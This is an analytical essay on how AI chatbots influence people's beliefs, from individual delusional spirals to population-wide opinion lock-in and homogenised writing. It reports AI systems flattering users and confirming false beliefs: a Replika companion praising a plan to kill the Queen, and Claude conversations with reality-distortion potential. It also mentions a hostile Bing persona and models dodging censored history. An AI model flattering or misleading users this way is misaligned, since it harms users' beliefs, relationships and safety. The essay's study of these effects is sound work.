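Her main real-life example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had discussed his plans with Sarai, a companion chatbot on the Replika app. Chail believed he was an assassin from the Star Wars universe. Sarai told him he was well trained and that his plan was "very wise". When he asked whether it still loved him knowing he was an assassin, it answered, "Absolutely I do".

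Unlike in the museum example, the false belief here came from the user. Osler argues that Chail used Sarai both as a notebook for developing his plan and as a companion whose agreement made a private fantasy feel like a shared reality. People often check what is real by asking someone else, as when a man with tinnitus asks his partner whether she hears the ringing too. A friend who heard about the crossbow would probably have looked alarmed.

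This adds something to the model by Chandra and colleagues, in which a user learns only from the facts she hears. For Chail, the agreement itself seems to have counted as evidence. It is less clear what we gain by saying that the delusion was spread across Chail and Sarai, since nothing in the case seems to favour that description over saying that the delusion was Chail's and Sarai encouraged it. A psychiatric assessment found that Chail was psychotic, so the case doesn't show that he would have stayed at home without a chatbot. Osler's view makes more of a practical difference for Otto. Telling him to check the chatbot against his own memory would be useless, because he uses the chatbot to remember.

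*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) examines more ordinary cases. It defines belief offloading by three conditions: a person adopts a belief partly because of what an AI system told them, they reason or act on it, and it keeps guiding them later. In one example, someone asks a chatbot to help word a complaint to a partner, and the chatbot adds that the partner was inconsiderate or immature. The user concludes that the partner doesn't respect them and starts an argument, and the belief influences later decisions about the relationship.

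Guingrich and colleagues contrast offloading a belief with delegation, in which the person hands over the research but keeps the decision. If Anna asks a chatbot for the number of deaths per unit of electricity and then decides for herself whether reactors are safe enough, she has delegated. If she believes they are safe mainly because the chatbot said so, she has offloaded the belief.

A chatbot's memory and a user's tendency to seek information that confirms her beliefs can reinforce each other.

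Guingrich and colleagues introduce the three conditions in their definition as jointly necessary, but later say that cases meeting only the first two may already count. They also don't measure how often offloading happens. But the contrast with delegation is useful because it suggests asking people why they believe something. Someone who has delegated should be able to give a reason other than "the chatbot said so".

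### How often conversations go wrong

The largest attempt to count such cases is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), in which the developer Anthropic analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the paper mostly measures the potential for each of these rather than whether it occurred.

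The first kind, "reality distortion potential", is the closest to the spirals described above. The researchers called it severe if Claude confirmed a delusion, such as the belief that the government was plotting against the user, or supplied made-up information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer.

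The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

The reality distortion cases typically resemble the simulated spirals. Users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built further claims on it. The researchers sorted these conversations into groups, and in most groups the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The most common cause was flattering agreement. Outright invention was rare, which fits the finding by Chandra and colleagues that a chatbot can mislead people without making anything up. When users wanted a moral verdict or a script for what to say, they usually came back with the next question, and the conversation didn't escalate this way.

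Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and they often said so or acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. Most of them expressed no regret. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of these users sent a message Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret something never tell the chatbot.

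There are good reasons to treat these figures as rough. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, they studied the company's own product, and outsiders can't examine the conversations. Claude itself rated the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so this test is fairly lenient. However, the authors published their instructions to the rating model, so other companies could run the same analysis, and several of the findings are unflattering to Anthropic.

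A more basic problem is that the study counts conversations rather than people. A rate of one in 1,300 could mean that many users have a bad conversation every few years, or that a small number have one every day. The study also lacks a comparison group. Someone who already believes the government is watching him may bring that belief to Claude, and a transcript can't show what he would have believed without Claude.

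Experiments can answer that last question, at least for milder effects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., Science, 2026) looked at personal conflicts. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, flattering replies can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. They can also make people trust the AI more, prefer it and depend on it. People affected by flattery would then have more reason to return for it, which could keep a loop going.

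Sharma and colleagues found a similar preference in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with at least moderate potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, probably because many of them already regretted it. A company that trained directly on these ratings would reward its model for misleading people in ways they don't notice.

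Anthropic's own preference training may do little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and kept the answers scored highest by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers, though the test was artificial.

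## What happens when a whole population and its AI systems influence each other

When a chatbot misleads one user, her friends and colleagues can still correct her. That gets harder if they use the same chatbot and it misleads them too. The developer of a popular chatbot may train each new version partly on what its users wrote and preferred, so one person's opinion can reach many others through the next version. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback could end in lock-in, where one belief dominates a population and contrary evidence no longer changes people's minds.

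### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Anna and 99 other people want to know how often nuclear reactors have serious accidents. In each round, everyone makes one new measurement, which is right on average but imprecise. Anna's private estimate is the average of her own measurements. Her combined estimate mixes her private estimate with the AI's report. The AI computes its report from everyone's combined estimates.

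Anna mistakenly treats the AI's report as an independent second opinion, although it already contains what she told it. If she got an alarming measurement in the first round, the AI's report partly repeats it, and she takes the repetition as confirmation. She then reports her estimate with more confidence, and the AI makes the same mistake by treating her confidence as new evidence, although some of it came from the AI itself.

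Qiu and colleagues use λ2 for how much each person trusts the AI and λ1 for how much the AI trusts each person. Trust of 1 means accepting the other side's confidence at face value, and trust of 0.2 means counting it for a fifth. If there are N − 1 people and one AI, then

Anna's next confidence = her own measurements so far + λ2 × the AI's confidence

the AI's next confidence = its own measurements so far + λ1 × (N − 1) × Anna's confidence

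Here confidence is the number of independent measurements that would justify it. Anna's confidence passes to the AI and back in two rounds, and returns multiplied by (N − 1)λ1λ2. The returning amount shrinks with each round trip if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

With 100 people and trust of 0.05 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25. With trust of 0.2 it is 4, so confidence quadruples every two rounds, or doubles every round in the long run.

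| Round | Measurements made by everyone, including the AI | Anna's confidence, trust 0.05 | Anna's confidence, trust 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 505 | 6 | 35 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 13 | 1,019 |
| 20 | 2,020 | 27 | About 1,050,000 |

At 0.05, Anna is if anything underconfident, since she makes little use of what the other 99 people know, but her estimate converges on the truth. At 0.2, she ends up about 500 times more confident than all the evidence could justify. Each person still makes one new measurement per round, but Anna's confidence doubles each round, so the new measurements carry too little weight to correct her estimate. The first two rounds permanently account for three-quarters of the weight in it, so any errors from those rounds remain.

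### What the theorem proves

Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if (N − 1)λ1λ2 is at most 1, and that the probability of this is zero if the product is above 1. As printed, the theorem refers to the private estimates, which can't be right, because a private estimate is only an average of someone's own measurements and converges on the truth no matter what the AI reports. The theorem seems to be about the combined estimate, since the proof in the appendix follows the error in that estimate. When the product is above 1, Anna's private estimate would still converge on the right answer, but it would have almost no weight compared with the echo.

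The theorem also doesn't specify how wrong the frozen belief will be. In the example with trust of 0.2, the equations imply that the group typically misses the truth by about 8% of the error in a single measurement. Anna would need more than 100 rounds to get that close alone. The group with trust of 0.05 takes roughly 70 to 100 rounds to become as accurate, but it keeps improving after that.

The group's final beliefs depend heavily on the early evidence. Independent errors mostly cancel out among 100 people, but errors from a shared source don't. If everyone spent the first two rounds reading the same misleading news report, the group would permanently keep three-quarters of the resulting error, however good the later evidence was.

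### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that nobody corrects for shared sources. This is partly realistic, since Anna can't know how much of a chatbot's answer comes from people like her. But she may suspect it, and suspicious users did better in simulations by Chandra and colleagues. Under this assumption, the general theorem also applies to three friends who talk only to each other and trust each other at 0.6, because it doesn't require an AI. Each friend hears from two others, and 2 × 0.6 is 1.2, so they too should freeze on a false belief. Either groups of friends often do this, or people are better at recognising their own opinions when they hear them repeated than the model allows.

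Qiu and colleagues describe the AI as only pooling what people believe, though their equations give it one measurement per round, just as they do each person. The threshold is the same whether or not the AI has its own measurements. Above the threshold, even an AI with much better evidence, for instance from tasks with checkable answers, couldn't prevent the freeze if its evidence arrived at a steady rate. But it could make the frozen belief much more accurate, especially if the good evidence came early.

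The most important assumption is that trust doesn't fall as the group grows. With a million users, trust of 0.001 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold, so almost any popular chatbot would cross it. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that trust tends to shrink in larger groups, because a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged its 100 users' confidence instead of adding it, λ1 would be 1/100, and the product would stay below 1 unless people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. It isn't clear whether real training is closer to adding or averaging. Preference training can turn a 60% preference among raters into near-certainty, which looks more like adding, but it does this once per update rather than in an endless series.

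*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose members learn from each other and from an AI system. Each person starts with one piece of evidence and never gets another. In every round, each person adopts a weighted average of their acquaintances' beliefs and the AI's output, while the AI's output moves towards a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. People always end up agreeing, but the belief they share can differ from the average of all the original evidence, which is the best they could do. The important result is the size of that difference.

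Averaging prevents runaway confidence, but the feedback loop can still do harm. If the AI updates slowly enough, its developer can weight people's beliefs in training so that people learn better than they would without the AI, across a wide range of social networks. If it updates too fast, practically no choice of weights does this, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced. Suppose a majority and a minority each talk mostly among themselves. The majority's evidence already counts for too much, and an AI that learns mainly from the majority makes this worse. Giving the minority more weight can help, but it may backfire if the two groups hardly talk to each other.

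Acemoglu and colleagues also find that several AI systems, each trained on one community or subject, reliably improve learning. Replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed on at least one subject. The result on speed is somewhat reassuring about chatbots that change only every few months, but less so about chatbots that search the web, which can pick up an opinion the day after somebody posts it. Because nobody in this model ever finds new evidence, it can't show whether people would eventually correct a shared mistake.

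### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the feedback loop with language models. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from OpenAI, played 100 people with opinions on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read opinions from the group and replied with one of its own. Each simulated person then updated their opinion according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. A larger model scored every opinion from 0 to 1.

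On all four topics, opinions bunched near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. Opinions on this question started in two camps, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

The instructions probably explain some of this. They described the authority as an expert, banned the simulated people from calling the issue complex, and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, so it would be surprising if many of them had stayed in the middle. GPT-4.1 Nano also played every part, so a latent bias in the model could have moved all 100 simulated people in the same direction even without a feedback loop. The simulation shows opinions converging, but lock-in also requires that those opinions resist contrary evidence, and the simulation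 couldn't test that because nobody received new evidence.

### What happened when ChatGPT's models changed

For real conversations, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a dataset from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. It contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They reasoned that if the loop is narrowing people's ideas, users' messages should become less varied over time, and the decline should speed up when a new version of the model, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one.

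They had a model list the concepts in each conversation and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, branching from general concepts to specific ones. A set of messages counts as diverse if two concepts picked at random from it are usually on distant branches. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Over time, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Both changes were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both groups.

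The results on model updates are more consistent. WildChat covers three switches to a new model version, and the main measure bent downwards at all three. But for the last GPT-3.5 update, only two of the six measures showed a significant drop, and one pointed the other way. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for language, time and other differences between them. All six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure's was not (p = 0.07). Because the six measures come from much the same conversations, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

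Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. With only three dates, anything else that changed around the same time could be responsible. Even if the updates caused the drops, they may not have done so through a loop. A new version writes different answers, and users respond to them, so their messages could become more alike even if the model learned nothing from earlier users. The measure also counts which subjects people mention, not what they think of them. A hundred people arguing about abortion would score as less diverse than a hundred people mentioning a hundred different subjects, however much the first group disagreed.

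An experiment would be far more convincing. An AI company could randomly assign users to models trained on older or newer human feedback and compare the users' opinions a year later. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outsiders could run a similar experiment with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### Could skill, data and models decline together?

Lock-in concerns beliefs, but people might also lose the skills they need to notice a false one. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, propose a model with three quantities: human cognitive skill (H), the quality of shared data (Q) and the capability of AI models (M). The share of thinking that people hand over to AI is u, between 0 and 1. The equations are

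rate of change of H = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

rate of change of Q = cH − dA + r_Q

rate of change of M = eQ − fS + r_M

A stands roughly for the AI-made text in circulation and S for the noise it adds to training. Both grow in proportion to u × M. The letters a to f are positive constants, and the r terms represent outside help, such as education, careful data selection and better model design. In words, people gain skill by thinking for themselves and lose it by handing their thinking to AI. Skilled people produce good data, which makes good models, but those models then produce text that makes the data worse.

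Wu and colleagues describe three regimes. In "co-evolutionary enhancement", people rely on AI only a little and all three quantities grow. In "fragile equilibrium", people rely on AI moderately, and outside help keeps everything at an acceptable level. In "degenerative convergence", people rely on AI heavily, so skill and data quality fall and the models end up producing work with little variety. Wu and colleagues predict a sudden switch from the first regime to the last at a critical value of u.

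The printed equations don't produce such a switch. For any fixed u above zero, they have exactly one resting point, which is always stable and moves smoothly as u increases. If a and b are both 1 and there is no outside help, skill settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 9 when people hand over a tenth of their thinking, 1 when they hand over half and 0.11 when they hand over nine-tenths. The three regimes then describe whether the system is rising, falling or staying put on the way to its resting point.

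The second gap is that M doesn't appear in the equation for H. With u fixed, better models therefore have no effect on human skill, and the loop in the paper's title never closes. It would close only if u depended on M, for instance because people hand over more thinking as models improve. That seems quite likely in practice and could produce a real tipping point, but someone would have to write down the equation and test it. Wu and colleagues present the model as conceptual, not as a validated description of society. It is useful mainly for its predictions, for example that people who rely more on AI will write less varied text.

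### Models that learn from other models' text

AI-made text can also influence later models without first changing anyone's mind, by ending up in their pretraining data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. Since January 2025 the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

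Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center analysis. They found clear signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, though on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Pew reports the share of pages its detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues adjust for the detectors' mistakes, including AI text they miss. That may explain much of the gap, but the 24% therefore depends on how well Visokay and colleagues estimated those mistakes.

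Models can lose rare ideas when they learn from other models' output. If 1 in 100 texts defends an unusual view and a model learns from 100 texts picked at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the view. If that happens and the next model learns only from the first one's output, the view can't come back, and other rare views will vanish in later rounds. Researchers call this loss of variety and quality "model collapse".

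Real training differs from this example in ways that mostly slow the process down. People still write most of the web, and older human text doesn't disappear when new AI text arrives. AI text is also less common on websites that many others link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages from the most central websites and 27.5% of pages from the least central, so a developer who favours well-connected sites will collect less of it. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, point out that nobody yet knows whether collapse occurs when many different models learn from each other's text, rather than when one line of models learns from its own. But people may also put less effort into their own writing. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that generative AI can change people's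 incentive to produce good data.

### Are people writing and thinking more alike?

In controlled experiments, people who use the same kind of AI help produce more similar work. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises two of these experiments. Padmakumar and He found that people's essays were less diverse when they wrote with a language model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas than non-users, but the group's ideas overlapped more because the model had suggested similar ones to different users.

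*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that writing converges in style even when people use models from different companies. Switching to another company's chatbot may therefore do little to prevent this.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Dolezal and colleagues sampled English-language websites over 33 months and estimate that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of new ones by mid-2025. In months with more AI text, websites were more similar in meaning (correlation 0.47). AI pages were 33% more similar to each other than other pages were, and about twice as positive in tone. But they found no significant evidence that writing styles were growing more alike or factual errors more common. Most American adults they surveyed believed both were happening, and 83% leaned towards the view that individual writing styles are disappearing.

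The monthly correlation is weak evidence of a cause, because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with AI text. The direct comparison of AI pages with other pages is better evidence, though people may use AI mostly for certain kinds of page, such as product descriptions, which were always similar and cheerful. The failure to find an effect on style isn't conclusive either, because the correlation was 0.24, in the expected direction, and 33 months are too few to rule out a modest effect.

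Other traces of individuality do seem to be fading. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tests whether researchers' English still reveals their native language, and finds weaker signals in texts written after language models arrived. Having a model rewrite the texts weakened the signals further, even in recent texts where they were already weak. Since few people have a chatbot rewrite everything, the paper treats this result as an upper limit on the current effect of language models.

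None of this shows that people's opinions are converging. As with "delve", people can change their wording without changing their minds. Web pages are also a poor measure of opinion, because one company can publish thousands that nobody believes. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be narrowing, but they measured how similar texts are, not what readers think. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people about the same issues for several years and compare those who use chatbots heavily with similar people who don't.

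If opinions converge, they may converge around several different points. Models from different companies seem to produce similar prose, but Buyl and colleagues found that models from different parts of the world disagree about the same politicians. Heavy AI users in Munich and Shanghai could start to write alike while their views of those politicians move further apart.

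## Whether AI influence differs in kind from culture and media

Newspapers, schools and churches have also made large populations think alike, so convergence among AI users wouldn't by itself show that AI is a new kind of influence. The continuity claim, that AI is not a new kind of influence, combines three claims: AI influence works by the same mechanisms as older social conditioning, it is similar in size, and it deserves the same rules and the same degree of trust. Some of these can be true while others are false. For example, a megaphone carries a voice through the air just as shouting does, but it is far louder, and many towns require a permit for one.

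### AI as one more cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a large model, like writing, print and internet search, is a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, rather than an agent with aims of its own. Markets and bureaucracies go further and compress what people know into a simple form that others can act on. Someone buying coffee only has to know the price, even though it reflects weather, wages and shipping costs they will never hear about.

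A chatbot's answer about nuclear power compresses what engineers, campaigners and journalists have written, and loses most of the detail. In an example from Farrell and colleagues, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the people who rated the model's answers. It feels like talking to one person because the chatbot is a character. People have always used invented characters to pass on information, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

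This argument is weakest in its account of what happens inside the model. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models have no conception of truth and falsity and simply sample text. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that strong models rely on the same claim across many differently worded questions. It also leaves out what models learn from tasks with checkable answers. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on this point, because most of the content in a model's answers to Anna about reactors came from people, whether or not the model believes anything about them.

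Farrell and colleagues think that comparing AI with earlier technologies such as print and economic statistics should raise our estimate of its possible impact. Print helped bring about the French Revolution. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks had reduced the economy to a few key statistics and paid little attention to the housing market.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue instead that AI's influence will be similar in size to that of earlier media. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, they predict that AI will mostly reinforce the ways people already come across political information. They expect that most people will still follow little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult. But in a survey cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, 79% of AI researchers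 were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of large-scale public opinion.

The persuasion experiments mostly support Nyhan and colleagues, because the effects of a conversation shrink so much within months. However, someone who avoids political news may still ask a chatbot about a vaccine, a strike or a quarrel with her husband, and the answer can expose her to a latent bias. The preprint also makes two exceptions. AI makes it easier for groups with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and governments that control its development can build their preferred narratives into it. The second exception could be very large, because so much state media already ends up in training data.

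### Machines that add to culture

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI's influence differs in kind from that of earlier culture and media. It treats culture as something that evolves through three processes: people come up with new ideas and practices (variation), pass them on (transmission), and adopt some more than others (selection). All three changed in Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder arrived from China, Gutenberg's press sped up copying, and the Renaissance revived classical tastes. Brinkmann and colleagues expect AI to change all three as well. Recommenders select what people see and chatbots pass on what others have written, but neither is entirely new. A machine might also come up with new ideas itself, which no book or television station has done.

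Their best example is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it had estimated a human would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started without any human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and became better than any person. Professional players' decisions had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also started inventing moves that neither people nor AlphaGo had played before.

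But Go players can see who won, and this affects whether an idea survives. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes an earlier experiment by Brinkmann's group in which people copied an AI system's unintuitive but better solution to a problem, but the people who learned from them didn't adopt it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) later found that such strategies can persist under certain conditions, including that they are easy to learn and teach and that people can recognise their success.

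These conditions are easier to meet in medicine or engineering than in politics. If a model produced a wholly new argument about the acceptable risk of a reactor, nobody could check it by playing a game. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that language models, unlike AlphaGo, mainly learn to reproduce what people have produced. But the word "delve" spread without any obvious advantage, so patterns in a model's output can spread even when they aren't useful.

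The two views are less opposed than they look. *Technohybridism* (2026) draws on both and describes AI's effect on language as an old process with a new kind of contributor. Languages have always changed as an unplanned by-product of many people's separate word choices, and machines now supply some of the words people choose from.

### What if ideas no longer needed people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason AI could eventually differ in kind from all earlier culture and media. Ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. An idea that harms its believers can still spread, but it tends to disappear if it ruins the communities that carry it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today.

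Kulveit and colleagues think this limit has given people some protection from the most destructive ideas. A printing press can copy a pamphlet, but people still have to write it, decide to print it and read it. AI is the first technology that might take over all of these roles. If it did, an ideology could harm people far more without dying out, because it would no longer need enough healthy believers to keep it going.

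Their early example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data for later models. Even a model from a different company, Llama 3.1 405B, easily produced similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. This is good evidence that a model can store and reproduce a cultural pattern that no person designed. But people did much of the spreading, and companies were able to largely suppress the character by modifying their models.

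Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People interpret a new technology, argue about it and organise against it, and Jedlička expects such conflicts to redirect or even reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They argue that companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits to influence politics and public opinion, which weakens resistance. They also expect societies to take time to develop defences against harmful ideas, while AI may produce new harmful ideas much faster.

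Neither side has measured how fast resistance grows compared with what people would be resisting. Jedlička's objection is also about how likely the outcome is, not whether it would be new. A culture that AI systems carried on among themselves would clearly differ in kind from television. Today AI writes or edits a large share of new text, but the beliefs in question are still held by people like Anna.

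### Chatbots and the evening news

Media can also push people's views of the world together or apart. In the 1500s the printing press helped Protestants spread ideas that earlier heretics couldn't, and made it easier to compare texts and notice contradictions. Social media gives each user a different selection of posts, whereas American network television showed most viewers the same few newscasts. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, cites research from the mid-1960s showing that 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts.

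Matthews tentatively expects chatbots to have an effect like that of network television. In one of his examples, people on X asked the chatbot Grok about a video of an immigration agent who had shot and killed a woman in her car, wanting to know whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok said she hadn't, although Elon Musk's company makes it and many conservatives in the discussion disagreed. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers. Their developers train them in similar ways on much the same text, so Matthews thinks large disagreements about such basic facts are unlikely.

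The philosopher Dan Williams adds that the shared picture comes from experts. Matthews quotes him as saying that social media "democratised information" and language models "technocratise it". According to Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media*, Williams argues that social media helped populists by exposing voters to non-elite opinions and making it easier to mobilise around them. In his view, chatbots would move people back towards expert opinion.

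A widely shared view of the world can still be a poor one. Matthews points out that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against segregation. If experts are wrong, a chatbot that repeats their view may spread the mistake to people who would otherwise have heard an objection.

In March 2026, the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch tested this idea in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, using survey data on people's political opinions to see how chatbots respond to users with different views. All the chatbots nudged users away from the extremes, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism. Burn-Murdoch reports that,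 on average, hardliners moved away from extreme beliefs even when the chatbot knew their politics.

James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), objects that the users were language models. He also says that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new position by giving 80% weight to the old one and 20% to the chatbot's answer. The experiment therefore assumed how far users would move instead of measuring it. It could still detect the direction of the chatbots' answers, but for a user at either end of the scale, any answer except complete agreement counts as a move towards the centre.

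Rosen-Birch's complaint that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy seems unfair, since Burn-Murdoch says he took it into account. But sycophancy does affect how much convergence we should expect. Suppose a chatbot's answer lies somewhere between its own default position and the user's, and s is how far it goes to meet the user, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). If w is the weight the user gives to the answer, then

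gap between two users afterwards = (1 − w × (1 − s)) × gap before

Suppose Anna rates the danger of reactors at 70 out of 100 and a colleague rates it at 20. With Burn-Murdoch's weight of 0.2 and a chatbot that never adjusts to its users, the gap between them falls from 50 to 40. If the chatbot moves halfway toward each person's view, the gap falls only to 45, and if it fully adopts each view, the gap stays at 50. If it exaggerates what they already think (s above 1), they move further apart, as happens in a delusional spiral. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) cites "AI psychosis" as evidence against Burn-Murdoch's conclusion, and sycophancy is also Matthews' biggest doubt. He suspects that it leads to delusions in only a minority of users, after they have given the chatbot a lot of context, but he says he doesn't know.

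Personalisation could weaken the convergence in the same way. Matthews argues that few people customise a chatbot enough to change its general outlook. That may be true of deliberate customisation, but a chatbot with a memory adapts to its users without their doing anything. Even without a memory, the wording of a question can affect the answer. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi warn that models may give people radically different responses depending on their exact words and implicit assumptions. If Anna asks "How dangerous is the reactor near me?" and her colleague asks "Why are people so scared of reactors?", the answers may reinforce the difference in their views.

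Differences between developers could even drive people apart. Suppose two people both rate the danger at 45, but one uses a chatbot with a default position of 30 and the other uses one with a default of 60. If each chatbot answers halfway between its default and the user's rating, and each user gives that answer a weight of 0.2, the two people will be 3 points apart after one conversation. If this continued at the same strength, the gap would approach 30 points. Burn-Murdoch's results suggest this could happen on a small scale, because Grok and its rivals pull in slightly different directions. It seems more likely on subjects that a government censors. Farrell and Shalizi note that Chinese models such as DeepSeek are trained to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

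So Matthews and Williams are probably right about short factual questions on which developers have no reason to disagree. Their idea is less convincing for long personal conversations, contested values and politically sensitive history.

### Comparing the features one at a time

AI influence differs only in degree from an older form of influence if more of the older form would have produced the same result. By this test, AI's ability to reply to Anna is a difference in kind from leaflets, since no number of them could have replied to her, but only a difference in degree from canvassers, since enough of them could have.

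| Feature | AI chatbots | Closest older precedent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Almost a billion users of general-purpose AI | Network television news | Degree |
| Tailoring | Answers depend on the user's words and sometimes on a memory | A canvasser, or a social media feed | Degree |
| Answering back | Replies to almost any question within seconds | A teacher or priest | Kind compared with mass media, degree compared with people |
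| What the system is optimised for | Predicting text, then approval from raters or users and following the developer's rules | Newspapers and feeds that compete for an audience | Degree |
| Who can change it, and how fast | A few company staff, within hours for instructions and weeks to months for training | The owner of a social media platform | Degree |
| Visibility of the source | Many unnamed writers behind one voice | A proverb or a rumour | Degree |
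| Number of rivals | A handful of large developers with similar training text | The three American television networks | Degree |

The reach of chatbots is easy to exaggerate, because many users mostly want help with code or emails. Matthews cites an internal OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use was asking for information rather than producing text or completing a task. User counts also don't show how many people ask about politics, religion or morality.

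What a system is optimised for affects which beliefs are likely to spread. A newspaper may print frightening stories to attract readers, and a feed that maximises engagement may favour outrage. Preference training is closer to asking each reader whether they liked the article, which encourages flattery more than outrage. Chatbots may therefore be better than social media for public debate, but worse for someone who is wrong about their own life, because flattery could reinforce the mistake.

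Farrell and Shalizi point out that the models behind advertising and social media feeds are cheaper to train than large language models, so companies can update them more often. But even a chatbot is much quicker to change than a textbook. China needed six years to introduce its new politics textbooks in every province. A company could give a chatbot new instructions about the same subject in an afternoon, and they would apply to every student at once.

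Farrell and Shalizi expect power to be less concentrated if small, cheap models become able to do much of the work of large ones. More developers could then compete, but this would not necessarily produce a wider range of opinions if they all trained on the same text and bought ratings from the same kinds of people.

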